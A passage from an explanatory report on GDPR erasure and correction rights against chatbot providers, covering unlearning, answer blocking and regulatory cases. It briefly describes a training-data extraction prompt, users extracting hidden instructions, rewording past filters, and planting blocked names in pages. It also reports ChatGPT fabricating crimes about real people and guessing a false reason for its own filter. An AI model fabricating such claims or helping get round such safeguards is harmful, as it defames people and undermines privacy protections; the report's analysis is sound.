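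### Side effects for other people, and for the person who asked

Unlearning can make a model worse for people who never asked for deletion. Grasshoff and colleagues report that performance may fall exponentially as developers remove more data. They also note that the losses can be greater for some groups than others, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy. Shrishak adds that people ask for deletion at different rates, so a group with little data to begin with may lose proportionally more of it. If a model that has lost information about Ilse starts mixing up the other members of the school board, those members could also complain about inaccurate data.

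Removing a person's data from a model can also expose the person who asked for it. Suppose someone has access to the model before and after OpenAI removes Ilse's data. If they ask both versions the same questions about a hundred retired teachers and only the answers about Ilse change, they can infer that she asked for deletion. They can also see what she wanted removed in the older version's answers.

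Researchers have demonstrated two attacks of this kind. In one, comparing the versions of the model from before and after deletion made it easier to tell whether a particular record had been in the training data. In the other, researchers working with simple models reconstructed the deleted records with high confidence. Exact methods do not prevent these attacks, because the risk comes from the difference between the versions rather than from leftover data. The provider can reduce the risk by removing many people's data at once, together with its other updates, and by withdrawing the old version.

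Even testing whether a deletion worked is difficult. A common test is to predict whether the person's data was in the training set, with a success rate of about 50%, the same as chance, counting as proof of deletion. Shrishak calls this unreliable, because the test may do no better than chance on a well-built model before anyone has deleted anything.

### Can Article 17 require retraining?

Juliussen, Rui and Johansen (2023), as quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argue in *Algorithms that forget* that full retraining is the only current method with a proven guarantee of removing the data. They conclude that a request for full retraining has a legal basis in Article 17 and "should be implemented for full GDPR compliance".

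The wording of the GDPR gives this view some support. Article 17(2), on informing other companies, requires controllers to consider cost, and Article 19 makes an exception for disproportionate effort, but Article 17(1), which contains the duty to erase, mentions neither. The technical premise is too broad, since SISA also meets the definition of exact unlearning, but a provider cannot apply SISA to a model it has already trained without shards.

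The CNIL, by contrast, lets a provider refuse a request, in principle, when retraining would be disproportionate. It also accepts that at present a provider generally cannot identify everything a model has memorised about one person unless that person supplies more information. If the provider can demonstrate this, Article 11 may excuse it from complying.

The CNIL's position has moved in providers' favour. In 2024, it said that providers should consider retraining whenever this was not disproportionate to their rights. The 2026 guidance adds the example of a public figure whose request the provider may refuse. In another example, which favours the individual, someone discovers that an AI model for insurers reveals how much they received for a claim. The CNIL expects the developer to propose a solution, though not necessarily retraining.

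Two other sources reject compulsory retraining for a single request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes requiring a company to erase a whole model because one person asked as an extreme and over-broad reading of Article 17. Kota argues that retraining would do little for the person if the training was lawful, only one person is asking, and tests show that the model is not leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider retraining at the next planned update. Kota acknowledges that this position has not been tested in enforcement.

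The better answer probably depends on the ground for erasure. If Ilse relies on a successful objection, the law already requires OpenAI to weigh its reasons against hers, so cost could plausibly count. If the article revealed her depression and OpenAI had no right to use it, ground (d) applies, which involves no such weighing. In that situation, Juliussen and colleagues have the stronger argument under the current text, although the Digital Omnibus could weaken it for sensitive data that a provider collected unintentionally.

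Both sides also tend to overlook that providers replace their models regularly, so the choice isn't only between retraining immediately and never retraining. The CNIL recommends periodic retraining that covers many requests together. If OpenAI is going to train its next model from scratch anyway, leaving out Ilse's article adds almost no expense, and the cost depends mainly on how soon OpenAI stops using the old model. A deadline for retiring old models would serve Ilse better than a right to immediate retraining, which providers would nearly always contest, but the CNIL's guidance does not set such a deadline.

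The guidance also warns providers that, if the techniques improve, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Ilse should therefore keep any refusal and the reasons for it, and ask again when the provider's circumstances change.

### Copies held by other companies

OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT in one place, because people use it on OpenAI's servers. Some other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and redistribute them. Suppose a publisher in Brussels downloads one that was trained on the article about Ilse and trains it further on its own archive. A software company compresses the publisher's version and builds it into an app for schools. If the original developer removes Ilse's data from its own model, the publisher's and the software company's versions don't change.

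Grasshoff and colleagues call such derived versions "models in the dark". Companies in these chains rarely know of anyone more than one step away, so Ilse cannot find the whole chain. She can ask the developer about the original model and the app company about the last one, but she cannot reach the models in between. The companies may also have combined several models, so nobody can tell which one her data came from.

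The developer's duties depend on how it distributed the model:

- If it offers the model only as a service, it has to update its own copy.
- If it gave the weights to particular companies, it has to notify each of them under Article 19, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The CNIL adds that the developer should supply an updated version and, if necessary, require customers by contract to use it.
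- If it published the weights, it has to take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform other companies that are processing the data.

Article 17(2) covers only erasure. If the published model generates the false statement that the board dismissed Ilse, a request for correction alone does not trigger this duty, so she should also ask for that statement to be erased.

Reasonable steps may not achieve much. By March 2025, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and a developer has no contact details for most people who download a model. It can still, for example, post a notice where it publishes the model, withdraw the old version and ask people to delete their copies. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could include an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software. But the files are often many gigabytes, and a company that has trained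 the model further would have to repeat that training on the new version.

Training sets also spread when people download them. The CNIL recommends that developers who share training sets log who downloads them, identify each version clearly and use the licence to require recipients to apply later erasures. These measures take little effort if the developer introduces them at the start, but they cannot recover copies that people downloaded before the measures were in place.

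When a developer removes data from a published model, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one to look for what was removed. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that updating models on a large scale may therefore sometimes be undesirable for the people whose data was removed. A developer can reduce this risk by handling Ilse's request together with many others in a routine release, but she then has to wait longer.

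## Blocking answers and correcting false statements

Because changing a model's weights is expensive and unreliable, providers mostly block the information from the chatbot's answers instead. OpenAI promises only this on its removal page. Blocking may be enough for Ilse, who mainly wants her neighbours to stop reading about the school board. It is less clearly enough for someone a chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, because the GDPR requires companies to correct or erase false data.

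### Where a provider can block an answer

A provider can train the model to decline certain requests, give it instructions with each question, filter questions and answers, or leave pages out of its web search.

Developers train a model to decline by writing refusals to requests such as "What is this woman's home address?" and adjusting the weights until the model refuses similar requests. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was doing this for requests for personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency*. The address can stay in the weights, though, and an unusual prompt may still make the model output it. Nasr and colleagues, for example, got ChatGPT to output training data by asking it to repeat a word "forever". OpenAI later made such requests a breach of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David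 Mayer'*.

Run-time instructions are text that the provider's software places before the user's question, usually without showing it to the user. OpenAI could add a line telling the model not to discuss Ilse's dispute, and it would take effect at once without any training. But models do not follow instructions perfectly, and users sometimes persuade them to reveal the hidden text, which here would mention the dispute Ilse wanted to keep quiet. The software could limit that risk by adding the line only when a question mentions her.

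An output filter compares the question or the answer with a list and stops the chat if it finds a match. Names are easy to match, but facts are harder because the same claim can be worded in different ways, such as "the board dismissed her", "she was sacked" and "she lost her post after the row". A second model can judge whether a sentence makes the claim, but it will sometimes miss the claim and sometimes block an answer that doesn't make it.

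The provider can also remove the newspaper article from ChatGPT's search results when a question names Ilse, much as Google delists a link. The model may then generate an unreliable answer from its weights instead.

| Method | What it leaves in place | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training to decline | Whatever the weights retain | Unusual prompts; later training |
| Instructions at run time | The weights, and the person's name in the instruction | The model ignores or reveals the instruction |
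| Filter on a name | The weights, and the name on a list | Other spellings get through; namesakes disappear |
| Filter on a fact | The weights, and a description of the fact | Rewording gets through |
| Leaving out search results | The page itself and the weights | Reprints at other addresses; guessing |

All five methods work only on the provider's own service, so they do not apply to copies of a model that others have downloaded. A filter on the ChatGPT website does not cover an app that another company has built on the same model, unless OpenAI applies it there too.

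OpenAI uses a related filter on the text used to train future models. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for a copy of all their data in its training sets, and then complained to the Dutch regulator. OpenAI replied that it had no index of people but could search for a verified identifier such as an email address. It found no match for the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The Commission closed the case when the complainant did not respond further. The promise would do little for Ilse, because an article about a quarrel with a school board is unlikely to include her email address.

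### The names ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the chat with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" whenever they typed the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reported that the same thing happened when people wrote the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left, which suggests that the filter checked answers as well as prompts. IFLScience found that ChatGPT would repeat "David Meyer", so the filter evidently looked for an exact match.

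Users soon found five more names that had the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* covers the likely reasons. In *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald republished, the New York Times asked some of the people concerned.

| Name | Best-known bearer | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | Disputed | OpenAI blamed a mistake by one of its tools |
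| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely linked him to bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | Unknown; he had not asked for a block |
| David Faber | American television news anchor | Unknown |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using the GDPR to delete his data from ChatGPT |

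OpenAI said it did not comment on individual cases and that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It said a tool had wrongly flagged "David Mayer" for this protection. By Tuesday 3 December the name worked again, but the other five still ended the chat, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

The Independent also asked ChatGPT for the reason, and it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets". That answer is not evidence of the actual reason, because the filter sat outside the model, which had no information about it and produced a plausible guess.

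### What blocking a name costs

A filter on a name blocks answers about everyone who shares it. When ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, some users thought the filter was meant for an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune. Others thought it was meant for a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, aged 94. The historian had spent his last years dealing with blocked payments and travel problems because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the filter was connected to him.

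Entrepreneur reported that after the fix, ChatGPT answered that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. For a common name, this is better than ending the chat, but it requires software that can tell those people apart. Without such software, each name added to the list also blocks everyone who shares it. If OpenAI blocked the names of 100,000 people and each shared a name with 20 others, ChatGPT could no longer write about two million other people who had not asked to be blocked.

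The person a filter is meant to protect may not like it either. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. He found it chilling that ChatGPT would falsely accuse academics and then leave them "effectively erased". Zittrain wrote an essay about his own block and called it "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death", according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs.

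A conspicuous block also makes people suspect that there is something to find. Futurism reported that within days an investor had collected the names and pointed out that several of the people had filed erasure requests. Journalists then had to explain who Hood and Turley were, and so repeated the false allegations of bribery and harassment to many more readers. In Zittrain's case, the obvious inference was wrong. Providers could avoid much of this by giving the same answer about Ilse that they give about any private person, such as "I have no reliable information about her". That would not work for a famous person, because the answer would itself be conspicuous.

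Blocking can also be misused. Anyone who wanted to stop ChatGPT from summarising a web page could have put "Brian Hood" in the text. Entrepreneur mentions a similar concern from the technology site Ars Technica, that attackers could use blocked names to interfere with the chatbot.

Finally, the provider has to keep a list of the people its chatbot should not mention, for as long as it runs a model that might mention them. The list would be more useful to a blackmailer than most of the original data, because everyone on it wanted something removed. Storing the names as codes helps little, since anyone who obtained the list could convert common names into codes the same way and look for matches.

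Techdirt concluded that hard-coded blocks are a cheap way to deal with legal threats but can't last as complaints increase. OpenAI had made a similar point to one of the first people to complain formally about a false answer.

### What the accuracy principle requires

Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires a controller to keep personal data accurate. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate in light of the purposes for which it uses them. This duty applies even if nobody has complained, unlike the duty to correct data under Article 16, which depends on a request.

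"Every reasonable step" is a standard of effort, so a single false answer does not prove a breach. Compliance depends on how the provider tried to prevent such answers and what it did once somebody reported one. Providers can also use the reference to purposes to argue that a language model exists to produce plausible text and that they warn users about mistakes. This argument works if the user asked for a limerick about Ilse, but not if he asked who she is, because the purpose of that answer is to inform him.

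### Whether an invented claim is personal data

The accuracy principle applies only to personal data, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a statement that a model made up rather than copied from its training data. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and the lawyer Per Meyerdierks, argues that the answer depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. A crime story with a villain called Ilse would not be information about the teacher in Ghent, but a paragraph stating as fact that the board dismissed her would be, whether or not it was true.

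Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* takes the opposite view. It compares ChatGPT to a friend who makes up a date when asked for someone's birthday. Nobody would think the friend had violated anyone's privacy, or had a legal duty to explain the guess and memorise the right date. ChatGPT does not fetch the date from a database either, so Techdirt argues there is no data to correct. The article accepts that a complaint would make more sense against a system that retrieves stored information before answering. ChatGPT now often searches the web first, so this concession covers much of what it does today.

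The comparison with a friend is legally weak. The GDPR exempts private conversations between people, but it covers automated processing whether or not there is a database. It also lists disclosure as a form of processing alongside storage, so displaying a claim about Ilse is enough for the law to apply. Even the Hamburg authority, which holds that a model's weights contain no personal data, says people can ask to have answers corrected. In any case, once ChatGPT has answered, the claim is recorded in somebody's chat log.

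Techdirt has a better point about the remedy, which is that a chatbot provider can only make a false statement less likely or filter it from the output, whereas a company that corrects a database entry can be sure the old one is gone. Regulators have still expected providers to act. In 2023, the Garante demanded that OpenAI's request tools cover false information about people, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand*.

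### The complaint about a birthday

noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false answers. It filed the first with the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reported that this was Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb.

ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for Schrems instead of saying that it did not know. Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to The Decoder, OpenAI refused and offered only to block prompts containing his name, because suppressing just the wrong date would have affected all other information about him. The company added that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told Schrems where the date came from.

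A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a useful test case because Schrems can prove the right date with a passport and the public has no interest in reading a wrong one. OpenAI therefore cannot claim that it has to weigh competing interests, and its only remaining defence is technical. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that a system that cannot produce accurate results about individuals may not be used to generate information about them.

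Read strictly, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about living people, since none is free of errors. The duty to take "every reasonable step" hardly demands that. But OpenAI was still wrong to refuse, because it treated the limits of the model's weights as limits on the whole service. ChatGPT's software could have recognised a question about Schrems and added his correct date of birth to the model's instructions.

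The procedure has been slow. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the log of the case, records these steps:

- 23 May 2024: the Austrian regulator tried to settle the matter and said that it would otherwise send the complaint to Ireland.
- 22 June 2024: OpenAI sent Schrems a reply to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete.
- 6 September 2024: the Austrian regulator decided that the case was not for it alone.
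- 20 January 2025: Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units.

In December 2025, the log had no later entry and the case was still pending. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists no OpenAI decision among its updates on older cases.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerns a far more serious falsehood about a private person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond in December 2020. It added that he had tried to kill a third son and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

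The answer correctly said that Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was close to the real one. noyb (2025) relies on these details in its complaint to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian regulator. Anyone in Trondheim who knew him would have recognised him from the answer, and might have believed the rest because they knew these details were true. The details also make it hard to argue that the story was not about him.

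Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI's terms warn that answers may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. noyb reads this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That reading is debatable, since an honest warning is one of the reasonable steps a provider can take. But a warning is not enough on its own, especially after a person has told the provider that its chatbot falsely says he killed someone.

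noyb asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine. Fine-tuning is an odd remedy for a claim that the model invented, because there may be no memory of it to remove. The model needs to learn to say that it knows nothing about Holmen, and ideally about millions of other private people too. noyb itself notes that OpenAI had since added web searches to ChatGPT, which might make the story less likely to come up again.

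noyb named OpenAI's American company in the complaint because it wanted the Norwegian regulator to decide the case. The complaint described the Irish office as a sales outpost with no real power over the model. The attempt failed, and the last entry in noyb's log, dated 30 June 2025, lists the Irish regulator as the lead authority. The case was still pending in late November 2026, after 20 months, and no regulator had said whether the story about Holmen broke the law.

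### German courts on false AI answers

German courts have acted faster, under other laws. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had written on X that taxpayers financed the campaign group Campact. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court accepted the case because the post was in German, for German readers and about a German association. The OECD's summary, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (March 2026), describes the principle as liability for publicly accessible false statements.

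In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic over false statements by its website chatbot. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the chatbot had described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. The error made the doctors look better qualified, and a consumer association brought the case to protect patients. The court held the clinic responsible because it ran the chatbot. The ruling was not final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, 2026).

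The ruling closest to a complaint like Holmen's came from a Munich court and concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One overview had wrongly connected two publishers with scams, according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (Bastian, 2026). The court held that the overview was "a self-contained statement" and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, as *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported. Google said it would appeal.

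Google could not avoid liability by warning users about possible errors. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* reports that the judges observed that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link, and that people can search the web without them. The same court would probably also reject OpenAI's similar warning as a defence.

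None of these rulings applied the GDPR, which does not protect associations or companies. Grok's post and Google's summary were also public, whereas Holmen read the story about him in a private chat. Defamation law usually requires that someone else has received the statement. The GDPR has no such requirement, which is its main advantage for Holmen.

The rulings still matter for data protection because they treat an AI answer as the company's own statement. This strengthens the argument that the provider, not the person described, should have to show whether the statement has a basis.

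### Whether blocking is enough under Articles 16 and 17

noyb's answer is no. In its view a company may not hide false information from users while it continues to process that information internally, which is why it asked for a change to Holmen's entry in the model itself. Techdirt would reply that there is no such entry. Grasshoff and colleagues agree with noyb on the technical point. Blocking an answer does not erase or correct anything in the model, and people have repeatedly found ways round such measures. They therefore see filters as an emergency measure for cases in which everything else would be disproportionate, which is also how the CNIL treats them.

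Both sides are right, but about different kinds of data. When the model invented the claim, as it did with Holmen, the false data consists of the answers, so a filter that reliably blocks them removes nearly all of it. The weights may still make the false story somewhat likely, but so might the weights of a model trained without Holmen's name in its data.

Blocking is only a partial remedy when a right answer exists. If ChatGPT stops giving any date of birth for Schrems, that erases the wrong date from its answers, which Article 5(1)(d) allows. But Article 16 gives him a right to correction, and he may well want people to find the right date. The provider can supply it at run time, and the same method would let Ilse add that she retired. Blocking Schrems's whole name, as OpenAI offered, would remove a great deal of accurate information to fix one mistake.

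Blocking is weakest when someone requests erasure of true information that the model has memorised, such as a home address. The address remains in the model's weights, and the provider still needs a legal basis for keeping it there. Article 17 requires erasure, and a filter only prevents disclosure. A filter can be a defensible stopgap until the provider replaces the model, if the provider tests the filter, tells the person that the address is blocked rather than erased, and leaves the address out of the next training run. A provider that closes the request once the filter is in place has not complied with Article 17.

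A filter also doesn't affect answers people have already received. If a neighbour asked about Holmen before the block, the murder story is still in the neighbour's chat history, and he may have copied it elsewhere. noyb asked that OpenAI notify everyone who had received the output. OpenAI could in principle search its chat logs for Holmen's full name, which is unusual enough to produce few false matches, and attach a correction to those chats. But it would have to search other users' private conversations, and the notice would remind people who had forgotten the story.

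## Complaints, regulators and courts

If OpenAI refuses Ilse's request or misses the one-month deadline to answer, she can complain to a data protection regulator, sue OpenAI, or do both at once, as the CJEU confirmed in a Hungarian case in 2023. A complaint is free and the regulator investigates it, but nearly all complaints about the large chatbot providers end up in Ireland, where they can stay for years. Ilse can sue in Belgium, but she would probably have to pay a lawyer.

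### From Ghent to Dublin

Article 77 GDPR lets people complain in the EU country where they live or work, or where the breach happened. Ilse would write to the Belgian regulator, and her complaint would then go through these steps:

1. The Belgian regulator checks that the complaint concerns her personal data. It will usually want to see that she asked OpenAI first.
2. It passes the complaint to the DPC in Dublin, the lead authority for OpenAI. The Belgian regulator remains Ilse's contact. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop.
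3. The DPC examines the complaint, puts it to OpenAI and often tries to settle it.
4. If that fails, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, including Belgium's. They have four weeks to object, and two more weeks if the DPC revises the draft.
5. If the DPC does not accept a well-founded objection, the EDPB settles the dispute, normally within a month or two. Its decision binds the DPC.
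6. If Ilse wins, the DPC issues the final decision, and OpenAI can challenge it in the Irish courts. If she loses, the Belgian regulator issues the rejection, so she can challenge it in a Belgian court.

Regulators can often settle disputes without the EDPB. The Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s *Annual Report 2025* describes a case about a terminated Microsoft OneDrive account in which another regulator objected to the draft decision, and the two agreed on a revised version. When a dispute reaches the EDPB, the board can also tell the DPC to investigate further. The DPC challenged such an instruction, but the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025.

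Article 78 of the GDPR lets someone take a regulator to court if they hear nothing about their complaint for three months. The regulator only has to report on progress within that time, so it can meet the deadline with a short letter and still take years to decide.

Ilse should attach her request and OpenAI's reply to her complaint. In a 2025 case, someone complained that Patreon had not dealt with an erasure request but could not supply a copy of the request or its date, and the DPC did not take that part of the complaint further. The DPC also advises caution about using AI tools to write complaints, because the results are often inaccurate or invalid. If Ilse used ChatGPT to write hers, she would be giving OpenAI more information about the school board.

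### How complaints end

The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. These included requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to its complaint-handling process. Erasure accounted for 17% of the complaints, up from 14% the year before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. This works out at roughly 520 complaints against organisations of every kind. The DPC says people often complain because an organisation replied late or did not explain clearly why it could not delete the data. The EDPB's 2025 review of erasure procedures also found that some organisations gave people too little information.

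At its 2025 pace, the DPC would need about two years to clear its open cross-border complaints, even if no new ones came in. Between 2018 and the end of 2025, it was the lead authority for 1,927 of these complaints and concluded 1,519, leaving 408 open. In 2025 it concluded 208 and received 315. The estimate is based on figures in the annual report, which does not give the average time a complaint takes.

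Individual cases can take much longer. One complaint concerns a request someone sent to Meta in 2018 for a copy of their data. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court in December. From April 2027, an EU regulation adopted in November 2025 will generally limit cross-border investigations to 12 to 15 months, with a possible extension for complex cases.

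Of the 208 complaints the DPC concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable settlement and only six in a decision on the individual complaint. The DPC issued a reprimand in four of those six, one of them with an order to change the company's policies, and found no breach in the other two. None of the six led to a fine.

A settlement may suit Ilse, who wants the answers to stop and does not need a ruling. It does little to help others with similar complaints, because the company can settle without accepting that the law required it to act.

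One of the two unsuccessful complaints resembles Matej's case. A person convicted of sexual offences asked Microsoft to remove three links from Bing searches on their name, arguing that they had served the sentence and could not find work. Microsoft removed one link because its content was less reliable and kept the other two. The DPC dismissed the complaint after considering the seriousness of the offences, the reliability of the sources and the public's interest in information about risks to children. Matej's €500 fine for inflated expenses would weigh much less, but the case suggests the DPC will accept a refusal if the company can show how it balanced the interests.

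### Suing the provider

Article 79 lets Ilse sue OpenAI in Belgium because she lives there. She can ask the court to order erasure or correction, and the judge does not have to wait for the DPC.

Ilse should ask for erasure as well as a promise about the future. In a 2025 case about the German bank Quirin Privatbank, the CJEU held that the GDPR itself does not entitle someone who is not asking for erasure to an order against future unlawful use of their data, though national law may. If Ilse asks only that ChatGPT never mention the dispute again, her claim may therefore depend on Belgian law, whereas a claim for erasure rests directly on Article 17.

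Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. In a 2023 Austrian case, the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR does not entitle someone to compensation unless it caused harm, but that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Awards can be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for someone whose only harm was losing control of their Facebook data through scraping. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer, could reasonably ask for much more.

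The main argument for collective actions is that a sum of €100 would not cover a lawyer's first letter. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, as Holmen did with noyb. Some countries also let organisations sue without anyone's authorisation. A 2020 EU directive, which covers GDPR breaches, requires every member state to let approved consumer organisations seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers.

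Collective actions work best against a practice that affects everyone in the same way. For example, a consumer association could challenge OpenAI's rule that every person must prove their identity. Members of an Italian association successfully challenged Google's standardised replies in Milan. Objections like Ilse's would be harder to combine because each one depends on the person's own situation. The German consumer association's collective action to stop Meta's training failed in Cologne.

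### What a regulator can order

Article 58(2) gives every regulator the same list of powers. Those that matter most to someone in Ilse's position are:

- to order the provider to comply with her request
- to order it to correct, erase or restrict data, and to notify anyone who received it
- to order it to change its practices in a particular way by a particular date, for instance by accepting screenshots as evidence
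- to limit or ban the use of data, temporarily or permanently
- to issue a warning or a reprimand
- to fine it, for breaches of people's rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The fine goes to the state, so Ilse would get nothing from it. It may also take time to collect. The DPC has issued €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but an Irish court has to confirm each one before the DPC can collect it, and in 2025 the DPC collected €125,000.

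The GDPR's list of regulators' powers does not mention AI models. In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB says that regulators can order a company to erase the part of a training set that it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole training set or the model itself, depending on the facts and on whether the measure is proportionate.

Proportionality would almost certainly rule out deleting ChatGPT's model over one newspaper article. Deletion would be more realistic if the company had no legal basis for any of its training. Even then, a regulator would have to consider the people and businesses that rely on the model, and whether the company could replace it within a reasonable time.

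### When a provider trained its model unlawfully

The EDPB considers three scenarios in which a model is used after its provider broke the law in training it. They differ in who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data.

| Situation | Does the earlier breach affect later use? |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model, which still contains personal data | Possibly; regulators decide case by case |
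| Another company runs the model, which still contains personal data | Possibly; it depends partly on whether that company checked how the developer had trained it |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it | No, because the GDPR does not apply to running it |

ChatGPT most probably belongs in the first row, because OpenAI both trains and runs the model, and large chatbots are hard to make anonymous. The regulator would ask whether training and running the model serve separate purposes and, if so, how far the unlawful training affects the legal basis for running it. If OpenAI relies on legitimate interest to run ChatGPT, the regulator can count the earlier breach against it when weighing the interests, since Ilse could hardly expect a company to keep using data it should never have collected.

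A bank that builds its help chatbot on someone else's model belongs in the second row. It has to find out where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check must be. If the bank deployed the model without asking and a regulator later ruled against the developer, its defence would be weak. It would have a much better defence if it had asked and received false answers.

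The third situation is the most contentious because a company could scrape data without a legal basis, train on it, remove the personal data from the model and keep the commercial benefit. The EDPB does not excuse the scraping, and regulators can still fine the company for it and order it to erase the training set. The GDPR would also still apply to what users type into the model, although the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not make processing that text unlawful.

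The rule makes sense for a person like Ilse, because an anonymous model no longer contains anything about her. But it also gives companies a reason to claim that their models are anonymous, so its effect depends heavily on how strictly regulators examine those claims.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's Garante has gone further against a chatbot provider than any other European authority, and a court has since annulled its fine.

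The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI had to give people better information, check users' ages and, by 15 May, run an information campaign in the Italian media. It also had to let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training and have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted.

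Judged by the changes it led to, Italy's ban on ChatGPT achieved more than many fines. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a research organisation, points out that OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks, before ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. These changes reached people in other countries too, and the removal form that Ilse used grew out of the same intervention.

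The Garante went on investigating. On 2 November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and to require a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It announced the decision on 20 December, as Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, reports. The Garante found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach
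- not identified a legal basis for training before it began
- informed people inadequately about the use of their data
- had no system for checking users' ages
- not carried out the information campaign ordered in 2023

None of these findings concerned a refused deletion request. The finding on legal basis mattered most for people like Ilse, because it would have supported erasure under ground (d), unlawful use.

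OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but the DPC did not formally recognise it as the company's European establishment until 15 February 2024. The Garante still had the power to act when it opened its formal case in January 2024, but Ireland was already the lead authority by the time the Garante finished the case in November.

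The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires a main establishment in the EU. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.

The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent its files on those to Dublin and kept the files on breaches that it considered complete before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for the distinction and observed that a regulator would have to examine the substance of a breach before it knew whether it had the power to do so. Different authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as had happened here. Other regulators with cases against OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

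The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other arguments, so it neither cleared the company nor confirmed that its training was unlawful. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this after the court's full reasons became available in May 2026.

The court's reasoning on legal certainty is sound, because a company needs to know which regulator it answers to. But it also means a company can take a nearly finished case away from a regulator by establishing itself in another country, and the new lead authority may have to redo much of the work. Under Italian law, the Garante could contest the judgment only before the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court.

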